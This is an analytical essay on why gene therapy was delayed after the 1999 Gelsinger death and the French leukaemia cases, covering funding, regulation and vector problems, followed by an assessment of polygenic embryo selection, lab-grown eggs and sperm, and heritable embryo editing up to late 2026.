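In many of these cases, funders were reacting to the state of the science, so a lack of money may be a result of a stall rather than its cause. Schwartz cut funding for expert systems after they had disappointed, and investors left gene therapy after a patient died in a 1999 trial. Karikó's reviewers also had some reason for doubt, since mRNA breaks down easily and the early versions caused inflammation. If funders are good at judging which technologies are promising, restoring the money would achieve little.

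But funders can judge badly, and their mistakes are hard to detect because the neglected work never gets done. In McNerney's model, progress depends on the number of attempts, and attempts cost money. A field that loses funding makes fewer attempts, produces fewer results and looks less promising to the next funder. It also loses students, who may not return if funding is restored. Maas suggests that early funding for AI based on logical rules, and hardware suited to it, may have delayed neural networks by decades. That is hard to verify, because neural networks also needed far more computing power than anyone had in the 1970s.

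The most useful evidence comes from cases where the expected payoff changed for reasons unrelated to how promising the science looked. Blood cancers are fairly close to such a case, because an accepted endpoint brought the payoff forward. Comparing them with other cancers, Budish and colleagues estimate very roughly that research investment rises by 7 to 23% for each year saved in bringing a drug to market.

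If the effect works in reverse, a rule that delays a drug's first sale by a year also leads companies to start fewer projects. This drop should be smaller for a company that can sell earlier versions of its product while it waits.

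## Gene therapy and the causes of its delay

Gene therapy companies had no earlier versions to sell while they worked on better ones. Doctors treated the first patient in an approved trial in 1990, but the United States did not approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until 2017. Between those years, a teenage volunteer died, several treated children developed leukaemia, regulators halted trials and many companies gave up. Nobody yet had a safe way to deliver the genes, so the field might have stalled even without the volunteer's death, which people often blame for a decade of delay. If the death did cause that delay, it did so mainly through regulation, stigma and lost investment.

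### How gene therapy works

Some inherited diseases result from a fault in a single gene, which leaves the patient without a protein the body needs. Gene therapy gives the patient's cells a working copy of the gene. Newer treatments edit the patient's own DNA instead, often with a tool called CRISPR. In CRISPR, a short piece of RNA guides an enzyme to a chosen place in the DNA, and the enzyme makes a change there.

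Doctors can treat cells outside the body or inside it. In the first method, they remove cells from the patient, usually the stem cells that make blood. A laboratory adds or edits the gene, and the doctors return the cells, often after chemotherapy to make room for them. This suits diseases of the blood and immune system, but doctors can't remove and return the brain or muscles. For diseases of those tissues, they put the new gene in a vector and inject it.

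The hard part of gene therapy is delivering the gene. Scientists could already copy human genes in the 1970s, but a vector has to get a gene into enough of the right cells without provoking a dangerous immune reaction, and the gene then has to keep working for years. Most vectors are viruses with their harmful genes removed, which are good at entering cells but are also readily attacked by the immune system. Mistakes are hard to undo because, unlike a course of pills, the treatment can't be stopped once the gene has been delivered.

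| Vector | What happens to the genetic material | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Retrovirus | It joins the cell's chromosomes, so the cell's descendants inherit it | It can switch on a nearby cancer gene |
| Adenovirus | It stays separate and is lost as cells divide | Strong immune reactions |
| Adeno-associated virus (AAV) | It mostly stays separate | It holds only small genes, and high doses can damage the liver |
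| Fatty particles | They usually carry temporary instructions for an editing tool | Most end up in the liver |

### Early promises and two disasters

The patient in the 1990 trial was Ashanthi DeSilva, a young girl with a severe immune deficiency. Doctors removed some of her white blood cells, used a retrovirus to insert the missing gene, and returned the cells to her. Distillations' *The Death of Jesse Gelsinger, 20 Years Later* (2019) reports that this helped give her a functioning immune system. However, she kept taking a drug that replaced the enzyme she lacked, so it was hard to tell how much the new gene had helped.

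Expectations still rose quickly. In 1995 W. French Anderson, one of the leaders of that trial, predicted that doctors would be using gene therapy regularly within 20 years. They were not doing so by 2015, so the technology had stalled relative to his forecast.

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of OTC deficiency, a disorder in which ammonia builds up in the blood. He controlled it with a low-protein diet and nearly 50 pills a day. In September 1999 he joined a safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania because he wanted to help babies born with the severe form, although the trial was not meant to improve his own health. Researchers infused an adenovirus carrying a working gene into the artery supplying his liver. He had a severe immune reaction, his organs failed, and he died four days later.

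Investigators found that the researchers had not told Gelsinger that high doses of adenovirus had killed two monkeys, or that earlier volunteers had suffered side effects. His liver function was poor enough that he arguably should not have received the injection. James Wilson, who ran the trial, had a stake in the company that owned the technology. In January 2000 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) suspended human research at Wilson's institute, which the university later closed.

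Officials also discovered that 691 volunteers in gene therapy experiments had died or fallen ill in the seven years before Gelsinger's death. The rules required researchers to report such cases promptly, but they had done so for only 39. Many of the volunteers were already very sick, so the therapy did not necessarily cause their deaths or illnesses, but the lack of prompt reports had made it hard for regulators to find out.

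A French team seemed to have achieved the first real cure. It treated ten children born without a working immune system by using a retrovirus to add a gene to their bone marrow cells, and reported success in 2000. Within a few years, four of the children had developed leukaemia, and one of them died. The virus had inserted its DNA near genes that can cause cancer. In 2002 the FDA temporarily halted several other trials.

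European regulators approved their first gene therapy, Glybera, in 2012. It treated a very rare disorder of fat metabolism and cost about €1 million. Doctors gave it to only one paying patient before its maker let the licence lapse in 2017. That year the United States approved its first gene therapy for an inherited disease, a form of blindness. US regulators then approved Zolgensma, for the muscle-wasting disease spinal muscular atrophy, in 2019, and Casgevy, the first CRISPR treatment, in December 2023. Casgevy treats sickle cell disease using the patient's own cells, which laboratories edit outside the body.

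### Who cut back after the setbacks

*Progress and setbacks* (Kapoor and Klueter, 2020) measured how much these events reduced research. It compared gene therapy with monoclonal antibodies, another technology that went through a crisis. Antibodies are proteins that the immune system uses to recognise foreign molecules. A monoclonal antibody is a single type, made in large amounts in a laboratory to attack one target.

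To date the setbacks, Kapoor and Klueter interviewed 14 industry experts and analysed more than 7,000 articles from the general press and scientific journals. They used a program to calculate the ratio of negative to positive words in each article, excluding words such as "cancer" that sound negative but only describe the subject. Articles on antibodies were most negative between 1989 and 1992, and those on gene therapy between 1999 and 2002. These periods closely matched the history they had pieced together from interviews and publications.

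They then used patents to measure research effort, because few organisations publish what they spend on a particular technology. Their data covered about 21,000 patent records for antibodies and 19,000 for gene therapy. They had already excluded about a third of the gene therapy patents, which seemed to be mainly about genetic testing. For each organisation, they compared the three years after a setback with the five years before that, which include the setback itself. In simplified form, their model is:

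expected patents = exp(a + b·P + c·P·F)

Here a is the organisation's usual level of patenting. P is 1 in the three years after the setback and 0 before. F is 1 for the type of firm in question and 0 for public research bodies, such as universities. For gene therapy, b was 0.14, so public bodies filed 15% more patents after the setback than before (e^0.14 = 1.15). For established drug companies, c was −0.40, so they filed 23% fewer (e^(0.14 − 0.40) = 0.77).

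The table converts their main results into percentages in the same way. Asterisks mark changes that are not statistically significant.

| Group | Gene therapy | Antibodies |
|---|---|---|
| All organisations | −11% | −24% |
| Public research bodies | +15% | −14%* |
| Established drug companies | −23% | −33% |
| Biotechnology companies | −29% | −15%* |
| Firms listed on a stock market | −30% | −36% |
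| Privately financed firms | −6%* | −12%* |
| Countries where capital moves easily | −25% | No clear difference |
| Countries where it does not | +10% | No clear difference |

The last two rows use an index of how freely investors can move money in and out of a country. The United States, Britain and Switzerland score high, while France, Japan and China score low. American organisations cut back on gene therapy even more than expected from this index, perhaps because Gelsinger died in the United States and the FDA halted trials there.

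Kapoor and Klueter suggest that listed companies cut back more because shareholders put more pressure on them for quick results. The same companies had invested heavily while things were going well. In 1993–95, when antibodies were out of favour, organisations filed more than three times as many gene therapy patents as in the years before. The dot-com crash of 2000–2002 might explain some of the later fall in gene therapy patenting, but antibody patenting did not fall then, so the crash was probably not the main cause.

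These figures show that companies cut back after the setbacks, but not that the cutbacks delayed any treatment. Patents may also be a better measure of spending in some organisations than in others. Kapoor and Klueter do not call the cutbacks a mistake, since some technical problems may be too severe to be worth pursuing.

### Whether one death cost the field a decade

The biochemist Jennifer Doudna, who later helped invent CRISPR gene editing, told Distillations that Gelsinger's death made gene therapy mostly "go away" for at least ten years. Researchers avoided the term in grant applications because it had become "kind of a black label". Live Science's *A tragic gene therapy death that stalled the field for a decade* (2025) reports that public and private funding dried up, and attributes the recovery to a better understanding of viral vectors and, later, to CRISPR.

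In Kapoor and Klueter's data, total patenting fell by 11%, much less than "go away" suggests, and public research bodies increased theirs. A field in disgrace would normally lose its university scientists first, as solar geoengineering did for decades. Some of these patents may have come from work that began before the death, but the comparison covers 2003 to 2005, when the stigma should already have had an effect.

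The dissenting view is that Gelsinger's death exposed a problem that would have stopped gene therapy anyway. In 1999 the Washington Post called the death the latest in a series of setbacks for an approach that had yet to deliver a cure. The French leukaemia cases arose independently, in a trial that used a different virus for a different disease and treated cells outside the body. If Gelsinger had never joined his trial, researchers would still have had one vector that could provoke a fatal immune reaction and another that could cause cancer.

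Wilson came to share much of this view. In 2009 he criticised the "hyperaccelerated transition to the clinic" of the 1990s, which he blamed on simplistic models, hopeful charities, overenthusiastic scientists, uncritical journalists and eager investors. On his account, the field had so much money before the crisis that researchers began testing treatments on people when the vectors were not ready.

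After Gelsinger's death, Wilson chose to make safe vectors more efficient rather than make efficient vectors safer. He turned to AAV, which provokes little immune response. His laboratory tested hundreds of versions, including AAV9, which became the vector for Zolgensma. Researchers did not identify AAV9 until the early 2000s, and they did not report until 2009 that it could reach nerve cells in the spinal cord from the bloodstream. Before then, neither money nor regulatory permission could have produced Zolgensma in its present form.

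The death may even have sped up the development of these vectors, because it led one of the field's best-funded researchers to give up on adenovirus. But a calmer field with more money might have tested more vectors at once.

Regulation probably delayed gene therapy less than problems with the vectors did. The FDA's halts in 2002 were temporary, and they stopped doctors from giving more children a treatment that had just caused leukaemia. China offers a rough comparison. In 2003 it approved Gendicine, an adenovirus treatment for head and neck cancer, years before any Western regulator approved a gene therapy. Gendicine never became an important treatment outside China, and the early approval did not lead to Chinese cures for inherited diseases.

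Few people objected in principle to gene therapy that changed only the patient's own cells. Altering embryos, whose descendants would inherit the change, was far more controversial. Researchers at Pennsylvania had broken ethical rules about consent and conflicts of interest, and the response was to tighten those rules. The stigma that Doudna describes probably did more harm by discouraging investors and young scientists than by persuading anyone that gene therapy was wrong.

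Lack of money is the most plausible source of additional delay. Drug companies usually pay for the large, late trials that universities can't afford, and those companies had left the field. But the treatments that eventually succeeded did not take unusually long once they had a suitable vector. The first trials of the American blindness treatment began in 2007, and the FDA approved it ten years later. Zolgensma entered trials in 2014 and was approved five years later. Its backers might have started sooner under better conditions, so the companies' departure could have added a few years of delay, though ten seems unlikely.

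### Why antibodies recovered sooner

Therapeutic antibodies also went through a crisis. The first ones came from mice, and patients' immune systems often rejected them. At the start of the 1990s, 15 of the 16 most important candidates failed because they did not work well enough. The American company Centocor won European approval in 1991 for Centoxin, an antibody against sepsis, but the FDA demanded more data and then refused to approve it. By the end of 1992, Centocor had to withdraw it in Europe because some groups of patients were dying at an unexpectedly high rate.

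Two years later, American and European regulators approved another Centocor antibody, ReoPro. By about 2012, five of the world's ten best-selling drugs were antibodies.

Organisations had cut their antibody patenting by more than twice as much as they later cut gene therapy patenting, so the size of the cut can't explain why gene therapy took longer. The FDA had been strict in both cases. A more likely explanation is that antibody researchers already had a solution, having begun to replace parts of the mouse protein with human ones before the crisis. ReoPro was one of these partly human antibodies. Gene therapy researchers had no comparable substitute for their vectors in 2002.

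A disaster in 2006 supports this explanation. Six volunteers in a British trial suffered multiple organ failure soon after receiving an antibody from the start-up TeGenero. Press coverage of antibodies turned sharply negative for a year and then recovered. As in Gelsinger's case, the trial had badly harmed healthy volunteers, but by then many antibodies worked and were earning money, so the fault clearly lay with one product. A harmful incident seems to do more lasting damage to a technology that has no successes yet, although two technologies are too few to establish a rule.

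### Gene therapy at the end of 2026

The most impressive recent success was a CRISPR therapy for a single patient. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated KJ Muldoon, a baby with a deadly metabolic disorder that, like Gelsinger's, stops the liver from clearing ammonia. They and their partners had designed the therapy for his particular mutation. BioPharma Dive's *Gene Therapy*, an overview of the field, reports that they made it in just a few months and that it appeared to be safe and to work. The doctors delivered it in fatty particles like those in mRNA vaccines instead of a virus, which made it easier to give him more than one dose.

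By mid-2026 the FDA had approved a dozen gene therapies for inherited diseases, including one for hearing loss. In July the FDA (2026) extended its approval of Casgevy to children as young as two. In September it approved Fayuvi, the first treatment for Sanfilippo syndrome type A, which progressively destroys children's mental abilities. According to the FDA, treated children between two and five maintained or improved their cognitive scores, while those of untreated children in earlier records declined. The trial had no control group of its own, so the agency accepted less evidence than it usually requires for common diseases.

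Fayuvi also provides a rare direct measure of regulatory delay. The FDA turned down an earlier application from its maker, Ultragenyx, in July 2025 because of concerns about manufacturing, then approved the therapy 14 months later. In the meantime, Ultragenyx won approval for another gene therapy, Genglycos, for a rare disorder of sugar storage. That approval also brought the company a voucher for faster FDA review, which it can sell to another drug maker (Jensen, *Ultragenyx, after setbacks, nabs first gene therapy approval*, 2026). The 14-month delay was long for a child with a degenerative disease, but short compared with the decades that gene therapy took to work.

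Delivering the gene still causes deaths. In 2025 two teenagers with Duchenne muscular dystrophy died of liver failure after treatment with Elevidys, made by Sarepta Therapeutics. Duchenne affects muscles throughout the body, so doctors have to give a very large dose of AAV, about 130 trillion virus particles per kilogram, or more than 6,000 trillion for a teenager weighing 50 kilograms. The normal gene is also too large for the virus, so Elevidys carries a shortened version. The FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments, and the company at first refused. The agency later restricted the drug to patients who can still walk, a group that tends to be younger and lighter.

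In November 2026 a more worrying problem emerged with Zolgensma. Its manufacturer, Novartis, had received reports of cancer in nine patients (Gardner, *Novartis reveals cancer cases possibly linked to gene therapy Zolgensma*, 2026). In two of them, tests showed that DNA from the vector had entered the patient's own DNA. *FDA Investigating Serious Risk of Malignancy Linked to Zolgensma Gene Therapy* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the vector DNA was in or next to a gene that can cause cancer when it is too active. Researchers have published two similar cases from other AAV programmes.

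This is much the same mechanism that caused leukaemia in the French children, and it involves the type of virus that researchers adopted because it seemed safer. The risk appears to be far lower, since doctors have given Zolgensma to several thousand children and the vector may not have caused all nine cancers. The FDA still considers the benefits greater than the risks, because the most severe form of the disease usually kills untreated children before age two. If gene therapy was vulnerable in 1999 mainly because it had no successes, the new cases should damage the field less.

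### The FDA's plan for personalised treatments

KJ's treatment was hard to repeat under the existing rules. Another child with the same disease may have a different mutation and need a slightly different therapy, and a company would normally have to seek approval for each version. The FDA's *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026), a draft published on 27 October, would let one application cover many versions.

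*One BLA, Multiple Variants*, from the Michigan biotechnology trade association MichBio, explains how one FDA license could cover several versions of a gene-editing treatment. The developer would define in advance which parts of the treatment can change, usually the guide RNA, which directs the editing tool to the patient's mutation. The FDA would then treat a new version within these limits as a manufacturing change instead of a new product. The developer would still have to check each version for unintended edits, but might not need a new clinical trial.

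If trials and an application cost $50 million and only ten patients have a given mutation, the cost is $5 million per patient before anyone makes a dose. If the same application covers 20 such mutations, and each additional version needs $2 million of laboratory tests, the total is $88 million for 200 patients, or $440,000 each. This would still be expensive, but insurers already pay more for several gene therapies.

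The draft applies only to diseases caused by known mutations in a single gene, and every version must make the same kind of edit. It is not binding and leaves open how developers should design the first trial. The public could comment on it until 27 November, so its effects will not be visible for some time.

The FDA has also been unpredictable. BioPharma Dive reports that the agency announced faster routes to approval while reversing earlier guidance and delaying or rejecting several treatments. Shares in gene therapy companies rose on news that Vinay Prasad, the official in charge of reviewing their products, was leaving. Investors evidently thought the regulator's decisions affected the companies' value.

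### Which obstacle is decisive now

Approval no longer guarantees that a company can stay in business. Many gene therapies cost more than $1 million per patient, and few have sold well even when insurers agreed to pay. BioMarin withdrew its haemophilia treatment after poor sales. Patients already had good conventional drugs, so many saw little reason to accept an irreversible treatment. Bluebird bio won American approval for three gene therapies but could not raise enough money to continue on its own. In 2025 it sold itself to private investors for a tiny fraction of the roughly $10 billion it was once worth.

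The main obstacle now seems to depend on which part of the body needs treatment. For many diseases of the blood and liver, researchers can deliver a gene or an editing tool well enough, and the main obstacle is that there are too few patients to pay for development. For diseases of the muscles and brain, the main obstacle is still delivery, because the required doses of AAV are unsafe, and more money or more lenient regulation would not change that. Treatments for common conditions such as diabetes are further away because these conditions rarely have a single genetic cause.

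For the rarest liver diseases, the financial and regulatory causes of delay are hard to separate, because part of the cost comes from the evidence that regulators require. If the FDA adopts its draft, the response could help to separate them. If companies start to develop treatments for dozens of mutations, the old approval rules were probably a decisive obstacle. If investors still stay away, the small number of patients is the more likely explanation.

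## Embryo selection, embryo editing and cloning

Few people object in principle to gene therapies such as Casgevy, but many object to choosing or changing a child's genes before birth. Critics of embryo selection, heritable embryo editing and human cloning say parents would come to treat children as products. They also fear a return of eugenics, the early-twentieth-century movement that tried to improve populations by controlling who had children. Despite similar objections, the three technologies have fared very differently. American parents can buy embryo selection for a few thousand dollars. As far as anyone knows, only one scientist has produced edited babies, and nobody has cloned a person.

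### How embryo selection works

In IVF, doctors collect eggs from a woman, fertilise them in a laboratory and transfer an embryo to her womb. For decades, clinics have been able to test the embryos before transfer. A laboratory takes a few cells from the part of the embryo that would become the placenta and looks for missing or extra chromosomes or for a faulty gene that runs in the family.

By contrast, thousands of genetic variants affect height, intelligence or the risk of diabetes, each very slightly. Researchers estimate these effects by comparing the DNA of hundreds of thousands of adults with their measurements, test results or medical records. A polygenic score adds up the variants that a person or embryo carries, weighting each by its estimated effect. The usual measure of a score's accuracy is R², the share of the variation in a trait that the score explains.

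If parents choose the embryo with the highest score, the expected gain over an average embryo is:

gain = E(n) · σ · √(R²/2)

Here E(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard normal distribution, and σ is the trait's standard deviation. R² is divided by two because a couple's embryos are siblings, and the genetic variance among siblings is about half that among unrelated people.

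For IQ, σ is 15. With ten embryos, E(n) is about 1.54. If R² is 0.16, the gain is 1.54 × 15 × √0.08, or about 6.5 points. The table gives the gain for other numbers of embryos and other scores.

| Embryos | E(n) | Gain if R² = 0.05 | Gain if R² = 0.16 | Gain if R² = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.8 | 4.9 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.7 | 6.5 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.9 | 10.6 | 18.8 |
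| 1,000 | 3.24 | 7.7 | 13.8 | 24.3 |

Extra embryos help less and less. Going from ten to a hundred raises the gain by about 63%, while quadrupling R² doubles it.

Companies can make the gain look twice as large by quoting the gap between the best and worst embryos. The worst of ten should score about as far below the average as the best scores above it, so the gap in the worked example is 13 points. Without the test, a clinic would choose an embryo without regard to IQ, and the child would be average for the batch. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026) reports that Nucleus, a New York start-up, quotes a gap of 14.3 points among ten embryos. By the company's own method, the gain over an average embryo is 7.2 points. With the R² of 0.19 that Nucleus reports, the formula gives almost the same answer.

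### Why real gains are smaller

Polygenic scores are usually worse at predicting differences between siblings than between strangers. If a variant is more common in well-off families, it will seem to raise test results even if it does nothing. Embryos from the same couple would grow up in the same family, so this part of a score's apparent accuracy is useless for choosing between them. The R² in the formula should therefore come from tests on siblings.

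In The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev used a sibling study to estimate that the highest achievable R² for IQ is 0.14, which would give a gain of about 6 points from ten embryos. Nucleus's 0.19 is above this supposed ceiling, possibly because of measurement error. Much of the data comes from UK Biobank, a British research database whose volunteers took a reasoning test lasting only a few minutes. Their results are noisy, which lowers the R² that any genetic score can reach.

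The score from Herasight, a rival of Nucleus, correlates at about 0.36 with siblings' results on the short test, which implies a gain of 5.8 points from selecting among ten embryos. After a standard correction for the test's unreliability, the correlation is 0.46 and the gain is 7.4 points. The correction makes sense, since parents presumably care more about ability than about the result of one short test, but it depends on an estimate of how unreliable the test is. Herasight also keeps part of its method secret, so outsiders can't fully check the score.

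*A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ* (Komando, 2026) cites an outside analysis that put Nucleus's real advantage at about 5 IQ points. Most of the companies' and critics' estimates for ten embryos fall between 5 and 7 points, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to.

Few couples have ten embryos, though. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) gives a typical range of three to eight viable embryos per IVF cycle, with a median of five. The number falls as women get older. The best-scoring embryo may also not survive freezing, fail to implant or be miscarried, and then the parents have to use the next best.

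These losses can wipe out most of the gain. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis, the independent researcher Branwen (2016) calculated that selecting among ten embryos with the best score of the time would add about 3 IQ points. Allowing for the eggs, embryos and pregnancies lost in two real groups of IVF patients reduced the gain to between 0.39 and 0.68 points. A score with an R² of 0.16 would raise the gain for the same patients to roughly 0.8 to 1.5 points. Young couples without fertility problems would do better.

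Scores also work less well for people without European ancestry, because most of the available DNA comes from Europeans. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, whose author discloses conflicts of interest, cites Herasight's estimates that choosing from five embryos would reduce the risk of diabetes by 47% for a European family but by 29% for an African one.

Even if selection produces a real average gain, parents can predict little about their own child from it. Karavani and colleagues tested a height score on 28 large families whose children had grown up. According to Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, the child with the highest score was the tallest in a quarter of the families. With about ten children per family, that is better than the one in ten expected by chance but far from reliable. Scores for IQ are less accurate than scores for height.

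Most parents would also want to select for more than one trait, which reduces the gain in each. Selecting for one trait can affect others. Carmi Lab notes that variants associated with higher IQ are also associated with anorexia and autism. Astral Codex Ten replies that parents don't worry about anorexia when they learn that a naturally conceived child is clever. This is reasonable if the added risk is small, but nobody has followed selected children for long enough to check whether it is.

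For diseases, the benefits can look much larger. Lencz and colleagues calculated that discarding only the highest-risk embryos would achieve very little, while choosing the lowest-risk one could substantially reduce the chance of a disease (*Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy*, 2021). The Infinitesimal puts the reduction at close to half for some scores. Gusev objects that such reductions can be misleading when doctors define a disease by a cut-off. If severe obesity means a body mass index above 40, moving a child from 41 to 40 counts as preventing it, though the child's health would hardly change. The objection is weaker for cancer, which a person either has or doesn't have.

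### Forecasts and the companies of 2026

In *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years. It is too early to judge the forecast, but nothing so far contradicts it. The technology arrived quickly. The company Genomic Prediction screened an American couple's embryos, and their daughter Aurea, born in mid-2020, is the first child known to have come from polygenic selection.

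The scores then improved about as much as researchers had thought possible. Karavani and colleagues worked with an R² of 0.043 for IQ and calculated that quadrupling it would double the gain, to about 6 points with ten embryos. If the companies' figures are right, this improvement took less than seven years. Researchers needed data on huge numbers of people, so it helped that DNA had become cheap to read. Branwen expected the gain never to exceed about half a standard deviation, or 7.5 IQ points, and Nucleus's figure of 7.2 is already close.

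Genomic Prediction and Orchid, which entered the market in 2023, sold estimates of disease risk but refused to predict traits such as IQ. Nucleus began offering such predictions in June 2025, and Herasight followed within weeks. Genomic Prediction charged $3,250 to test five embryos, according to Astral Codex Ten. Nucleus charges about $6,000 for up to 20, and the Daily Caller News Foundation reports that Orchid charges around $12,500 for five. A cycle of IVF costs roughly another $15,000.

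Herasight has accused its competitors of bad science. It says that Genomic Prediction reported accuracy among unrelated people instead of siblings, that Orchid's Alzheimer's predictor gained accuracy by including age, and that Nucleus's predictions are unreliable. Nucleus has attracted the most attention. *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (Fechtel, 2026) describes Nucleus's advertisements in the New York subway, with slogans such as "Have a smarter baby". In September 2026 the advertising industry's own watchdog recommended that Nucleus change or drop several claims, including that it could accurately identify the embryo with the highest future IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal.

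Most professional societies oppose the service. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that clinics should not yet offer polygenic screening, because the evidence that it is safe and effective is too weak. This opposition has probably kept many clinics from recommending it, but companies still sell it. Patients can have their embryos tested for ordinary medical reasons and send the data to Nucleus themselves. An embryo-testing company mainly needs customers and investors, whereas geoengineering researchers needed their colleagues' approval to get grants and publish papers.

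No public count exists of the children born after polygenic selection, but they must be a small minority, since only 2 to 3% of American babies come from IVF. Branwen doubted that embryo selection would ever reach more than about 10% of the population. IVF requires women to take hormones for weeks and undergo minor surgery, and a cheaper or more accurate score would not change that. The main limit in the United States is therefore IVF itself, which produces too few embryos and is too unpleasant and expensive for most fertile couples to choose.

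### Where the law forbids selection

The United States has no specific law on which genetic tests parents may use to choose an embryo. Most other countries with large IVF industries do restrict them. Ishii (2026), in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, compared the rules in ten countries:

| Country | Selection by polygenic score |
|---|---|
| United States | Allowed |
| United Kingdom | Unlawful |
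| Russia | Perhaps allowed for diseases |
| China, Japan, Spain, France, Germany, Italy, Australia | Probably not allowed |

Most of the restrictions predate polygenic scores. They limit embryo testing to serious inherited diseases, chromosome problems and a few other medical purposes, so they exclude polygenic tests without mentioning them. Ishii's figures for 2019 imply that only about 7% of the IVF cycles in these ten countries took place in the United States.

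In the UK, the law is the decisive obstacle. British clinics already test embryos, and American companies already sell the analysis that scores them, so parents could start using the scores almost immediately if Parliament allowed it. In 2025 *The Guardian* reported that British couples were requesting the raw data from their embryo tests and sending it to Herasight, one of the American companies. The regulator can't easily stop parents from learning the scores this way, though it can stop clinics from using them to choose an embryo.

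Restrictions on embryo testing can also loosen. Germany and Italy once banned it for any purpose, and both now allow it for serious genetic diseases. Ishii thinks some countries might eventually permit polygenic selection against serious diseases that appear late in life. Public opinion might settle close to the results of American surveys, in which most respondents approved of selection against disease and about half accepted it for intelligence.

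### Lab-grown eggs and sperm

Shulman and Bostrom thought very large changes would become possible if scientists could make eggs and sperm from stem cells, a process called in vitro gametogenesis. Scientists could turn a skin cell back into a stem cell, multiply it, and develop the resulting cells into hundreds of eggs. Parents could then choose from hundreds of embryos instead of five, without the hormones and surgery used to collect eggs.

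Scientists could also repeat the selection without waiting for the embryos to grow into adults. They would choose the best embryos from several couples, turn some of the embryos' cells into eggs and sperm, combine these, and choose again. With ten embryos per round and an R² of 0.16, five rounds would add about 33 IQ points if the gains simply accumulated. The actual gain would probably be smaller, because each round uses up some of the genetic variation, and nobody knows whether a score remains accurate so far outside the normal range. The child would also be a remote descendant of the original couples, which many parents would not want.

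In 2016 Japanese researchers led by Katsuhiko Hayashi grew eggs from the skin cells of adult mice and produced healthy pups, though only a few per cent of the embryos survived to birth. Human eggs are much harder to make because they take far longer to mature and need support from ovarian tissue that scientists also have to grow. The cells must first lose the chemical marks that keep them skin cells, then acquire those of an egg.

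In 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University tried a quicker way to make human eggs. It put the nuclei of human skin cells into donated eggs and induced these eggs to discard half their chromosomes, as a normal egg does. The team made 82 such eggs and fertilised them. About 9% developed long enough that a clinic could in principle have transferred them, but all of these embryos had the wrong combination of chromosomes. The method also uses one donated egg for each new egg, so it would not solve the shortage of eggs.

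Branwen reported that in 2016 researchers were talking about making human eggs and sperm from ordinary cells within five or ten years. By late 2026 nobody was known to have had a child this way. In 2025 Hayashi told *The Guardian* that viable lab-grown human eggs and sperm were perhaps seven years away. The science is the decisive obstacle. British law would forbid clinics to use such eggs, and American regulators would want extensive safety data, but nobody can yet reliably make a human egg from ordinary cells. Money is available, since infertile couples would be obvious customers, several start-ups are working on the problem, and Herasight considers the small number of embryos a key bottleneck (SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*).

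### Heritable embryo editing

Embryo selection can only choose among variants the parents already carry. Heritable embryo editing changes an embryo's DNA, usually with CRISPR, and the child can pass the change on.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but clinics could already prevent him from passing it on by washing his sperm, so the editing exposed the girls to risk for little medical benefit. Neither girl received the exact mutation that naturally protects some people, and the evidence suggested that their cells did not all carry the same changes. A third edited child was born in 2019. That December a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

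Chinese guidelines already forbade what He Jiankui did, but they did not stop him. The reaction seems to have been a stronger deterrent. Scientists around the world condemned him, and in 2021 China made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo. In 2019 a Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, said he wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness. The Russian health ministry called this premature, and he is not known to have gone ahead.

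The American restriction is unusual because Congress never passed a separate ban. Instead, since 2015 it has added a rider to the FDA's yearly budget that forbids the agency to consider any application for a trial involving heritable changes to an embryo. Nobody can lawfully start such a trial without the FDA's permission, so the rider works as a ban as long as Congress keeps renewing it. Another budget rider, dating from 1996, denies federal money to research that destroys embryos. The bioethicist Françoise Baylis and her colleagues surveyed 106 countries in 2020 and found that 75 prohibited heritable editing and none explicitly permitted it.

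These laws may not have delayed much so far, because most families with a single-gene disease don't need editing. They can have their embryos tested and choose one without the disease, which is safer than editing and already offered by clinics. If both parents carry one faulty copy of a recessive gene, on average three-quarters of their embryos will be free of the disease. With five embryos, the chance that all of them are affected is about one in a thousand. If one parent has a dominant disease such as Huntington's, that chance is usually about 3%. Only a few couples, such as those in which both partners have cystic fibrosis, can't have a healthy child through testing.

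Editing would have a much larger market if it could reduce the risk of common diseases. In 2025 the geneticist Peter Visscher and his colleagues calculated that changing a fairly small number of variants could greatly reduce the risk of heart disease, Alzheimer's and several other conditions. But researchers would first have to find the variants that cause each disease. A polygenic score can use variants that merely tend to be inherited alongside the causal ones, but editing those variants would achieve nothing. Each additional edit also increases the risk of damage. In 2020 researchers at Columbia University found that cutting one gene in human embryos often made them lose part or all of a chromosome. Newer editing tools avoid cutting both strands of DNA, which should make this less common. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, which has an interest in promoting selection, says that editing many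 places at once "may be quite a few years away".

At least three American start-ups were nevertheless working towards heritable editing by the end of 2025: Manhattan Genomics, Bootstrap Bio and Preventive. Preventive had raised $30 million from investors including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. It said it would not try to produce a baby until it had shown the method was safe. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, it had also looked for countries where it could work lawfully, such as the United Arab Emirates. In May 2025, three international organisations for gene and cell therapy had called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing.

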